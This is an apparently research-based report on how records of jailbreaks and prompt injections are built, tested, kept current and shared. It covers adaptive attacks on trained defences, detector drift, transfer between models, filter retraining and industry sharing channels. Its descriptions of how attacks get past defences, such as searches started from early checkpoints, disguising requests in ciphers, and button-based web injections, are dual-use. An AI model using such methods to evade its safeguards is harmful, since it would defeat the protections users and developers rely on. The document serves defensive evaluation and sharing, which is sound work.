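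Some searches for attacks fail because they start in the wrong place. A standard search that uses the model's gradients had low or near-zero reported success rates against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore injections. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, began the same kind of search on a version of the model saved early in training, when it was still easy to fool. They used each result as the starting point for attacking a later version, until they reached the finished model. Success rose to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Attackers don't normally have those saved versions, but the researchers found ways to exploit the same weaknesses without them.

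A search for attacks can also fail because it receives no useful feedback. Dhouib and colleagues reduced the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, then tried to break their defence with PISmith, the program that trains an attacking model. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at zero, so it had no partial success to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues don't count this as evidence of robustness and limit their claims to static attacks.

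Old attacks sometimes succeed more often than new ones. Google's team tested both against eight defences, using three attack methods, and in 8 of the 24 combinations the old injections, optimised against the undefended model, had the higher success rate. The team suspects that some defences disrupt the search for new injections without making the model more secure. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates new injections, also sometimes gives lower success rates than a static attack. This mostly happens with weak defences, where a blunt command works better than a subtle one. The test's rules also exclude unchanged old attacks, even if one of them was the best available. A sensible estimate therefore counts a case as vulnerable if any attack, old or new, has worked on it.

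### What stored attacks are good for

Stored attacks take few resources to run and don't change, so they are useful for comparing one version of a model with the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates for matched attacks on successive Claude models. The rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% after a minor update. The rate for one of the attacks that needs the fewest resources, a single attempt at persuasion, went from 0.42% to 7.63%.

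Part of Fable 5's better result came from refusing to engage with prompts at all, which isn't the same as robustness. But for the persuasion attack, the difference remained among the prompts the models answered. A company that tested Fable 5 and assumed the result would hold after the update would have been wrong.

A regression test is most informative when an attack that used to fail starts working, because the developer then knows that something has changed and can look for the cause. If every stored attack still fails, the model may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the catalogue. The test should also include ordinary tasks, because a defence can stop attacks by interfering with the user's work. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, a filter reduced the success rate of attacks on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked tasks that the model completed also fell, from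 64.0% to 42.9%.

### How to test with a catalogue

The first precaution is to hold out whole families of attack. Suppose a catalogue has ten families with 100 records each. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the records, every family will still have about 80 in the training data, and the test will mostly measure whether the model recognises familiar strategies. It is better to train on eight families and test on the other two, then repeat with a different pair until every family has been held out once. This takes five training runs, which the developer can do on a smaller model if the full one is too expensive. The developer should list the results by family, because an average can hide a family on which the model got worse.

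In Google's study, the team held out tools but not attack methods, and they acknowledge that they can't say how well the training protects against other methods. The previous section's result for the Qwen model trained on saved injections is better evidence, because the researchers tested that model with adaptive attacks absent from its training data.

Part of the catalogue should stay private, even from the people building the defence. Each time developers use a test score to choose between versions, they fit the defence a little more closely to that test. A separate team can hold the private records and run them only on the version intended for release. If the results lead to further changes, the next release needs some new private records, which it would need anyway as attacks change.

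Fresh attacks should then target the finished system, with its filters and warnings in place, because that is what an attacker will face. The catalogue can supply the starting points, as it did for *BrowseSafe++*. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of situations when the strongest attacker started with no stored strategies, and in 34% when it had a fixed store from earlier attacks on an older model. Flash resisted in only 5% when the attacker started with an empty store and saved each new success for use in later situations. A store of attacks made the test much harder when it was built up during the test from attacks that had worked on the same model.

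A report on the results should state the number of attempts, the model that ran the attack and the information available to that model. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, the same model could score 100% or 66%, depending on who attacked it and for how long.

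## How long does a record stay useful, and on which models?

A stored attack becomes less useful when attackers move on to other methods, or when a developer changes the model it worked on. Either can happen within months. How much defenders gain from a record also depends on how quickly they use it, because some defences can block most attacks of a given kind after a single example.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

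In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which users posted and voted on at the website JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. Many of the templates used to test the detector were probably also in its training data, so the results may understate how fast attacks change. The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, and the researchers assumed that attackers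 were not adapting to the detector.

### Letting the detector label its own training data

Retraining on newer attacks should help, but paying people to label every new prompt is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried having the detector do it, which they call self-labelling:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector trains on them.
2. The detector labels all the prompts that arrive in the following week.
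3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, and retrains the detector.
4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

A detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of attacks over the whole period, with false alarms held to 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining it weekly on its own labels reduced the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as retraining on human labels.

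The method works as long as attacks change gradually. Suppose the detector gives a familiar prompt a 99% chance of being a jailbreak and a reworded version an 80% chance. It labels the reworded version as an attack, trains on it, and can then detect a version slightly further from the original. But if it gives a wholly new attack only a 5% chance, it labels that attack harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

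The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of automated attack that were not in their data. Among the prompts that drew harmful responses, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Another method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful response. A language model separates the jailbreak from the request, and a program then tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the program reports a jailbreak. Active monitoring doesn't depend on what the jailbreak looks like, so it doesn't go out of date in the same way. It had a false alarm rate of 1%, and the researchers suggest using it to bring new attacks to human analysts.

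Self-labelling also needs enough human labels at the start. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, also removed the benefit. The oldest records in a catalogue can therefore remain valuable after attackers have stopped using them, because the accuracy of later labels depends on them.

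### When the developer retrains the model

An attack can also stop working because the model has changed. Chang and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a developer repeats pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or the safety training that comes later. They ran pretraining three times on each of 25 collections of text, then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. Each of the 150 final models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

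The prompts included 91 attack templates. The best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, compared with 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text. The table shows three other comparisons.

| What the two models share | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | A template's lead of 10 to 20 points is reversed | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first |
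|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75.0% | 2.2% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining text only | 60.9% | 25.3% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 26.6% | 91.9% |

The results in the last column look much more reassuring for anyone who keeps a catalogue. The researchers took the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on another. Even on a model with different pretraining text, those prompts worked about 92% as often as on the first. This is compatible with the 27% because several templates can have similar success rates. If five succeed between 80% and 85% of the time, a small change can put a different one first while all five remain dangerous.

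The most effective old prompts are a reasonable way to check whether a new model is still vulnerable, but to find its worst weakness, a tester needs to run the whole catalogue again, or at least a broad sample.

These results probably overstate how well attacks carry over in practice. All the models had the same design, and nearly all had the same safety training. The largest had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. Real updates also change more than the order of the training examples. The automated judge counted many refusals as answers, and a check against human labels lowered the average share of prompts answered from 52.8% to 27.8%. The difference between shared and separate pretraining runs remained when the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves.

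Models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different attacks. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same text, starting values and order of examples, but small differences in how the processors carried out the calculations produced models that broke on noticeably different prompts. A record therefore needs to identify the specific trained model, because a description of how it was trained would fit several.

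The pattern of successes can also help identify the model. Using 50 randomly chosen prompts, the researchers could tell 98% of the time which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from. An outside tester might use this method to detect when a company has replaced the model behind a chatbot without announcing it, although nobody has shown that it works after a more substantial update.

### When the record comes from another company's model

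The web-agent test *It's a TRAP!*, which ran the same 630 combinations of task and injection on six models, gives a clearer picture of transfer between different companies' models. Injections that succeeded against GPT-5 had an average transfer rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

Much of this difference arises because far more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 (273) than on GPT-5 (80). The 71 that worked on both are 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Knowing that an injection worked on one model roughly doubles the chance that it works on the other, from 43% to 89% when the other is DeepSeek-R1 and from 13% to 26% when it is GPT-5.

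A recorded success against a model that rarely fails is still more useful than one against a model that often fails, but a low failure rate doesn't always mean that a model is well defended. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, perhaps because it was a poor agent that completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks. The injections that worked on it also worked on the other models about 70% of the time.

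Whether an injection works also depends on how it appears on the page. Of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button and three used a link. In a controlled comparison on a copy of Gmail, buttons worked between 46% and 66% of the time on three models, and links between 6% and 9%. If a record contains only the wording, a company that tests that wording as a link could wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

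*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's strength and the similarity between two models help predict whether it will transfer from one to the other. The study tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, ten times each. A jailbreak's strength is its average score for harmfulness and usefulness over the ten responses. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and zero nine times has a strength of only 0.09, although a catalogue that records the best attempt would list it as a success.

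Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. The researchers measured this by giving both models the same harmless prompts and checking whether prompts that were close together in one model's internal representations were also close together in the other's. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs of very similar models and between some dissimilar pairs. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. A company that builds its model by imitating another will therefore probably inherit some of the original's weaknesses, and has reason to prioritize records of attacks on the original.

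### Turning one example into a thousand

A defender who records a new attack may have little time before other people copy it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a few examples can provide. A language model read one successful jailbreak, summarised its strategy, and wrote new prompts that used the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. It produced 1,000 of these variants for each of six strategies. The researchers used the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts to train a filter that checks prompts before the chatbot answers.

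With one example of each strategy, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%. In one altered version, the attacker wrote the request in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. In another, the attacker hid it in a paragraph for the chatbot to complete, instead of in a table or a computer program. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when the researchers trained the filter with all the variants, and about 12% of the time when they trained it on copies of the original examples alone.

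A simpler defence searched prompts for text patterns typical of attacks. It worked well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the altered versions, so a catalogue that reduces each attack to a pattern loses much of the protection.

Peng and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of harmless prompts as minimal. They set the filter's threshold to keep refusals at the original level, but they took their harmless training and test prompts from the same collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that the filter had partly adapted to that collection. The result is weak evidence of how the filter handles harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as role-play, which caused most of the unnecessary refusals in the WildJailbreak experiments.

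The method also assumes that somebody notices the first successful attack. Relying on this may be acceptable if each success does little harm, but not if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. The study didn't test whether attackers who know how the filter learns could design attacks to evade it.

### Looking up similar attacks

Retrieval defences search the catalogue of recorded attacks whenever a prompt arrives, so the model doesn't need retraining. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a program converts every stored prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each new prompt, finds the four closest matches, and gives them to the chatbot, with a safe response to each, before the chatbot answers. To add a new attack, the developer only has to store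 some examples of it.

Very few are needed. The researchers started with up to 50,000 ordinary harmful requests and added examples of one new attack at a time. For two of the three attacks they tried, the search found the right examples nearly every time once the store held 8 to 16 of them. The full defence used 100 examples of each attack, with these average results on three open models:

| Attack | No defence | With retrieved examples |
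|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into Marathi | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Hiding the request in a writing or coding task | 58.3% | 9.7% |
| Asking for warnings in place of refusals | 53.4% | 20.4% |

In the last row, the attack still worked a fifth of the time even though the search almost always found the right examples, so showing a chatbot how to respond safely doesn't guarantee that it will. The defence also roughly doubled memory use and lengthened a standard knowledge test from 49 seconds to 81. Scores on ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge changed little on average, but those tests contain nothing that looks like a jailbreak, so they can't show whether the chatbot refuses too much.

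Chen and colleagues argue that their method is more practical than Rapid Response because it avoids repeated retraining. But Rapid Response retrains only a small separate filter, not the chatbot, which weakens their argument. Their study doesn't compare the two methods on the same attacks.

Later designs differ mainly in what they store. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) turns past attacks into written safety rules. *From static to adaptive* (2025) holds new entries in a short-term store that searches skip. It keeps only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples for the long term, which reduces the risk that one bad entry will affect later decisions.

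*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines stored prompts with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. The system can search for new material every week or month. It also checks the chatbot's responses and stores any prompt that produced a harmful one. Starting with an empty store, it went from catching 3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It did worst on attacks in which another model keeps rewording the prompt, because the resulting prompts resemble one another less.

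With a full store, GuardrailAgent caught about 94% of attacks. The best existing filter in the comparison caught 72% on the same chatbot but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for GuardrailAgent. GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt, which is a long wait before a chatbot begins to answer.

GuardrailAgent's learning has a blind spot similar to that of self-labelling. In a test on jailbreaks that drew harmful responses, its response check caught only 15.9% of those its prompt check had missed. The system can't learn from the rest unless they appear in outside sources.

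### Updating a filter in use

The best evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese company Sangfor. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how it updates the filter it sells to other businesses. They criticise retrieval defences because an attack has to occur before anyone can store it, and because stored attacks protect poorly against variants. Sangfor instead retrains its filter, in a process much like Rapid Response. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The company keeps the most useful of these and trains a new version of the filter.

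An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. From April to June 2026, Sangfor had to respond to 15 new threats. Some were new subjects, such as requests for help with gambling, and others were new ways to disguise a request. The automated process handled 14. It failed on an attack in languages with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in those languages too.

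Sangfor tests each new version on all the earlier threats before releasing it. The company uses a score out of 100, which both missed attacks and false alarms lower. A version passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it needs more training or new examples.

The company compares each version only with the previous one, so a filter could lose 4 points in each of six updates, 24 in total, and pass every time. This didn't happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe. The score for the first threat was 96.65 when the company dealt with it and 96.24 five versions later. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would catch a gradual decline, but the company would have to keep the old results.

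Sangfor also retrains from the same starting model each time, using all the examples it has kept. If an update goes badly, it can return to the previous version. If a record is faulty, Sangfor can simply delete it, and the next version won't have trained on it.

### What a record should carry

A record should give both the date an attack was discovered and the date it was last seen in use. In the *JailbreaksOverTime* data, an old template could stay popular for months, so age alone is a poor reason to drop an attack from a filter's training data.

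The model version should identify the pretrained model, the safety training and any filter separately, because a new filter can block an attack while the model behind it stays just as vulnerable. If a company doesn't disclose these details, the date of the test is the best substitute. The table adds a history of retests to the invented phishing record from earlier.

| Date of test | What had changed | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter |
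|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | First report | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 5 March 2026 | Filter trained on variants of the attack | 58 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 June 2026 | New safety training, same pretrained model | 41 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 November 2026 | New pretrained model | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The other results show that the filter alone was still stopping this attack. A company that looked only at the last column might have decided in June that it no longer needed the filter's training on it.

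A test result should expire when the developer changes the model or its filter, or after a fixed period if the developer doesn't announce changes. The attack itself should stay in the catalogue. Retests need enough attempts to be convincing. If an attack fails in all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the upper limit is about 3%.

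Even then, testing the attack less often is safer than deleting it. A company that had deleted its copy of the persuasion attack on Claude Fable 5 would have missed the jump in the attack's success rate after the minor update. Deletion makes more sense for a record that has a wrong label or makes a filter block harmless prompts.

An attack can be retested only if the catalogue keeps the input that worked. To protect users' privacy, GuardrailAgent can store just a summary of a prompt or the numbers that represent its meaning. *From static to adaptive* stores the chatbot's internal response to the prompt, which may have no meaning in a different model. Such records can help detect similar attacks, but nobody can use them to test whether the original attack works on a later model.

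## How do organisations share records of attacks?

Organisations that share attacks on AI models mostly borrow their methods from threat intelligence, the branch of computer security that collects and shares information about attackers. Banks, hospitals and software companies have exchanged such information for decades, using standard formats and rules about who may see it. The channels for AI are only a few years old, and the one most likely to carry inputs that work as attacks is open to only six companies.

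### Threat intelligence in ordinary computer security

Much threat intelligence consists of indicators, the traces that a particular attack leaves. One common indicator is a file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A bank that finds a malicious program on its network can send the hash to other banks, which can search their own machines for the same file without needing a copy of it. Another indicator is the internet address of a server that the program contacts for instructions.

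Many organisations write indicators in a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), so that software can read them. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for, the date from which it applies and, optionally, an expiry date. Separate entries describe malicious programs, attack methods and the groups behind them. Links connect the entries, so an analyst who receives one hash can find the program it belongs to and the group that uses it. An entry called a sighting records that somebody has seen the indicator in use.

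For sensitive material, senders use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol, which set how far a recipient may pass it on.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it from the sender |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
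| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so a sender has to trust recipients to respect them. This is easier in a group whose members know one another. Many such groups are information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each serving one industry, such as water, finance or health care.

### What carries over to AI

Handling labels and trusted groups work as well for a jailbreak as for a computer virus. Indicators such as hashes work less well, because an attacker can reword a prompt in many ways. If an attacker can replace each of 20 words in a jailbreak with one synonym without weakening it, there are 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million, each with a different hash.

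Malicious files have the same problem, since changing one byte changes the hash. Defenders therefore prefer indicators that take more effort to replace. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators in a "pyramid of pain", with hashes at the bottom and attackers' methods at the top. An attacker who loses a server has to set up another, but someone typing a jailbreak into a chatbot may not need a server. The strategy is usually the part of a jailbreak that lasts longest.

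Prompt injections leave more of the traces that traditional cyberattacks do. The hidden instructions sit in an email or on a web page, and an attacker who wants to steal data needs somewhere to send it. A company can block that destination no matter how the attacker words the instructions.

Defenders can also write indicators that match more than one wording. NOVA, a tool that the security researcher Thomas Roccia released in 2025, supports rules based on keywords, similarity of meaning, or a language model's judgement of whether a prompt fits a description. A looser rule catches more rewordings, but probably also more harmless prompts.

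Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than software flaws. When a software company learns of a flaw, it corrects the code and issues a new version, and customers can check whether they have it. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model or add a filter, but either usually makes the attack succeed less often without ruling it out, so there is no clear date after which a shared jailbreak becomes harmless. Gemini 2.5, for example, still followed many new injections after Google had trained it to resist them.

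Some attacks on AI products can be fixed in the same way as ordinary software flaws. In 2025 Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email leak a user's data, and gave the flaw an identifier on the CVE list. The attack relied partly on how Copilot handled links and images, which engineers can change in the product's code.

Only part of the record for the invented phishing jailbreak in the earlier sections fits into STIX. The jailbreak's strategy could become a method-of-attack entry and each report of it a sighting, with the prompt attached as a file. But STIX has no standard field for the temperature setting or the success rate (6 of 10 attempts). Its confidence score, from 0 to 100, expresses how sure the sender is that the information is correct, so entering 60 for a 60% success rate would mislead recipients. Organisations can define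 extra fields, but these help only recipients whose software recognises them.

### What the largest AI companies exchange

The main closed channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. The agreement covers three categories of information:

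- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models and ways around their safeguards, including jailbreaks, other adversarial inputs and data poisoning (tampering with training data).
- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, with information about who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

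The Forum says the scope is limited to major risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to swear would probably not qualify. Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement in which it helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and threat reports from OpenAI.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories". The Forum gives "artifacts related to jailbreaks" as an example of what members may share, so some of the repositories probably contain working inputs.

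Recipients may use shared material only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, improving defences against known attacks, and generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model where it has a known safety gap. A member can therefore train a model on variants of one jailbreak shared by a rival, the method used in *Rapid Response*.

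The Forum has not disclosed how many jailbreaks its members exchanged, who contributed them, or how many worked on the recipients' models. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no measurements. A member could publish measurements without revealing any jailbreak. It could test each batch on its model on arrival, test it again along with new variants after retraining, and publish the success rates.

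Members may also benefit unequally. In *It's a TRAP!*, injections that worked on GPT-5 usually worked on DeepSeek-R1 too, but most of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 failed on GPT-5. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the company with the best-defended model supplies records that are useful to nearly everyone, but receives many that don't affect its own model and has to sort through them. It still has a reason to take part, since even a small share of a large collection can include many attacks that do work on its model.

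The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish, and is exploring exchanges with governments.

### MITRE's two channels

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than 15 partners, including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. An organisation that has suffered an attack sends in a report, and contributors receive anonymised reports from others. Access to these reports gives companies a reason to contribute, and anonymity protects them from embarrassment.

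However, an anonymous report is more useful for learning about an attack method than for checking a particular system. If it leaves out the name and version of the affected model, readers can't tell whether it concerns a product they use. Including those details may let other companies guess who was attacked, especially when few businesses use that product for that purpose.

MITRE publishes methods openly in ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of methods for breaking into computer networks. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and links them to countermeasures and case studies. MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence that it works:

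| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic or laboratory setting |
| Demonstrated | Testers have shown that it works against a realistic AI system |
| Realised | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

One case study describes how researchers in 2019 got a malware detector from the security company Cylance to pass many malicious files by adding text from a harmless program to them. A defender can learn from this that a detector may give too much weight to harmless content, and can test other products for that weakness without having the original files.

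The grades help a company decide what to prepare for first, but they don't measure how well an attack works. Gradient attacks on images can succeed nearly every time in a laboratory, yet few criminals are known to have used them. A crude jailbreak that rarely works counts as realised once somebody has used it to cause an incident. The grades also depend on what victims report, so a technique that attackers use in secret will look less mature than it is.

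ATLAS stays useful longer than a list of prompts because it records techniques, which don't change when someone rewords a jailbreak. MITRE also publishes it in the STIX format, so security teams can load it into software they already have. But a developer can't retrain a model on an entry that covers role play, ciphers and automated searches together. The finer categories in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* are much better for checking whether a training set has gaps.

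### AVID and the meaning of "vulnerability"

Anyone can read the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and it accepts reports from outsiders. An AVID report names the developer and deployer of the affected system and the model or dataset involved. It describes the problem and can include measurements and links to evidence. Reports cover security, ethics and performance, including failures such as biased answers as well as attacks.

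AVID used to have a second type of entry, the vulnerability, for problems its editors had reviewed and judged to be established. While rebuilding the database in 2026, the project added 277 reports but stopped declaring vulnerabilities until there is agreement on what the word means for AI.

Vulnerabilities are harder to count in chatbots than in ordinary software. A software vulnerability is usually a specific mistake in the code, so two people who report the same mistake have found one vulnerability. Jailbreaks have no such natural unit. In the conversations that the WildJailbreak researchers studied, the chatbots had 105,438 vulnerabilities if every use of a jailbreak tactic counts, 5,688 if only distinct tactics count, or one if every tactic is treated as a way to persuade a chatbot to break its rules.

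The definition of a vulnerability affects how companies respond as well as the total. Software companies often promise to respond to a vulnerability within a fixed time, and customers may ask how many remain open. A company can never clear its list if each wording of a jailbreak counts separately, but if all jailbreaks count as one vulnerability, the list never changes and gives nobody a reason to act. AVID's decision avoids false precision but leaves readers to judge how serious and how well supported each report is.

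### Government channels in the United States

In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It contains checklists of what to report and explains what the agency may do with a report, such as warning other organisations.

The playbook depends on CISA, whose role has since become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA had been absent from public discussions of a new White House group on AI and cybersecurity. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of essential services.

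The White House proposed a sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It would give companies and agencies a formal way to exchange incident reports and information about threats and vulnerabilities. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" in February 2026, with no launch date. There has been no public sign of an opening since. The official in charge said the government wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts.

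IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres rather than creating a new one. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument has some force. A bank that finds an injection in its customers' email will want to warn other banks, and it already has a channel for that. An industry centre is less suited to a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots, because only the model developers can retrain the models.

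A newer government scheme, Gold Eagle, deals with vulnerabilities in ordinary software rather than attacks on AI models. The White House (2026) launched this clearinghouse in July 2026 under an executive order signed in June. AI models now find software flaws so quickly that companies struggle to check and repair them all. Gold Eagle collects the reports, removes duplicates, and helps decide which flaws to fix first, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

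Gold Eagle's reports describe flaws found using AI, which may be in software such as a web browser or a banking program. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email is not a flaw of this kind. A fault in the software around a model, like the one behind EchoLeak, might qualify. Gold Eagle can also recognise duplicates more easily, because two reports can point to the same lines of code.

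### Did the law that protects sharing survive?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for sharing. It lets companies share information about cyberthreats with one another and with the federal government. It also exempts them from antitrust liability for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so it would otherwise be a concern whenever rival companies exchange information.

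Congress gave the act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress temporarily extended it again when it was due to expire in September 2026 (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). As of 5 December 2026, the act's protections remain in force, but they will end on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

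Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act to 2035 through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Both parties support a long extension. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul wants the bill to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January 2027.

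The lapses seem to have done less damage than companies feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting to share. That matters more for AI than for banking, because many AI developers have not joined a sharing group yet.

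Even while the act is in force, it may not cover every attack on a model. It defines a cybersecurity threat by its potential effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information in it. An injection that steals email clearly meets this definition, but a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is harder to fit, because the computer keeps working and nobody's data leaks. A company could still argue that the prompt defeats a security control. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but wants Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, which copy a model by training another on its answers.

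### Antitrust and liability

The Forum says it has its own legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Contracts can require members to keep a jailbreak secret, but they can't exempt members from antitrust law. Capabilities of concern are probably the most sensitive of the three categories, because a warning that a new model can help with cyberattacks may also show rivals how advanced the model is and when it might be released. A jailbreak for an existing chatbot reveals much less about a company's plans.

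Companies also worry that a record could become evidence against them. If a developer receives a jailbreak in March and someone uses it to cause harm in June, a lawyer could argue that the developer knew of the danger and did too little. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's similar warning about Gold Eagle, that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting vulnerabilities there. The 2015 act offers some protection, but Wiley's lawyers advise companies to check whether it fully covers their participation and to review contract terms.

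Another official channel became riskier for companies in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security replaced a council where government and industry had discussed threats to essential services. The new council's founding document omits the liability protections that members of the old council had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

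The Frontier Model Forum argues in its 2026 brief that sharing an attack with other companies shouldn't automatically create a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they benefit from limiting such duties. A workable rule could base the duty to report on the harm an attack has caused, whether or not the company has shared it, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting an attack by withholding it from the Forum.

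### Trade secrets, formats and outsiders

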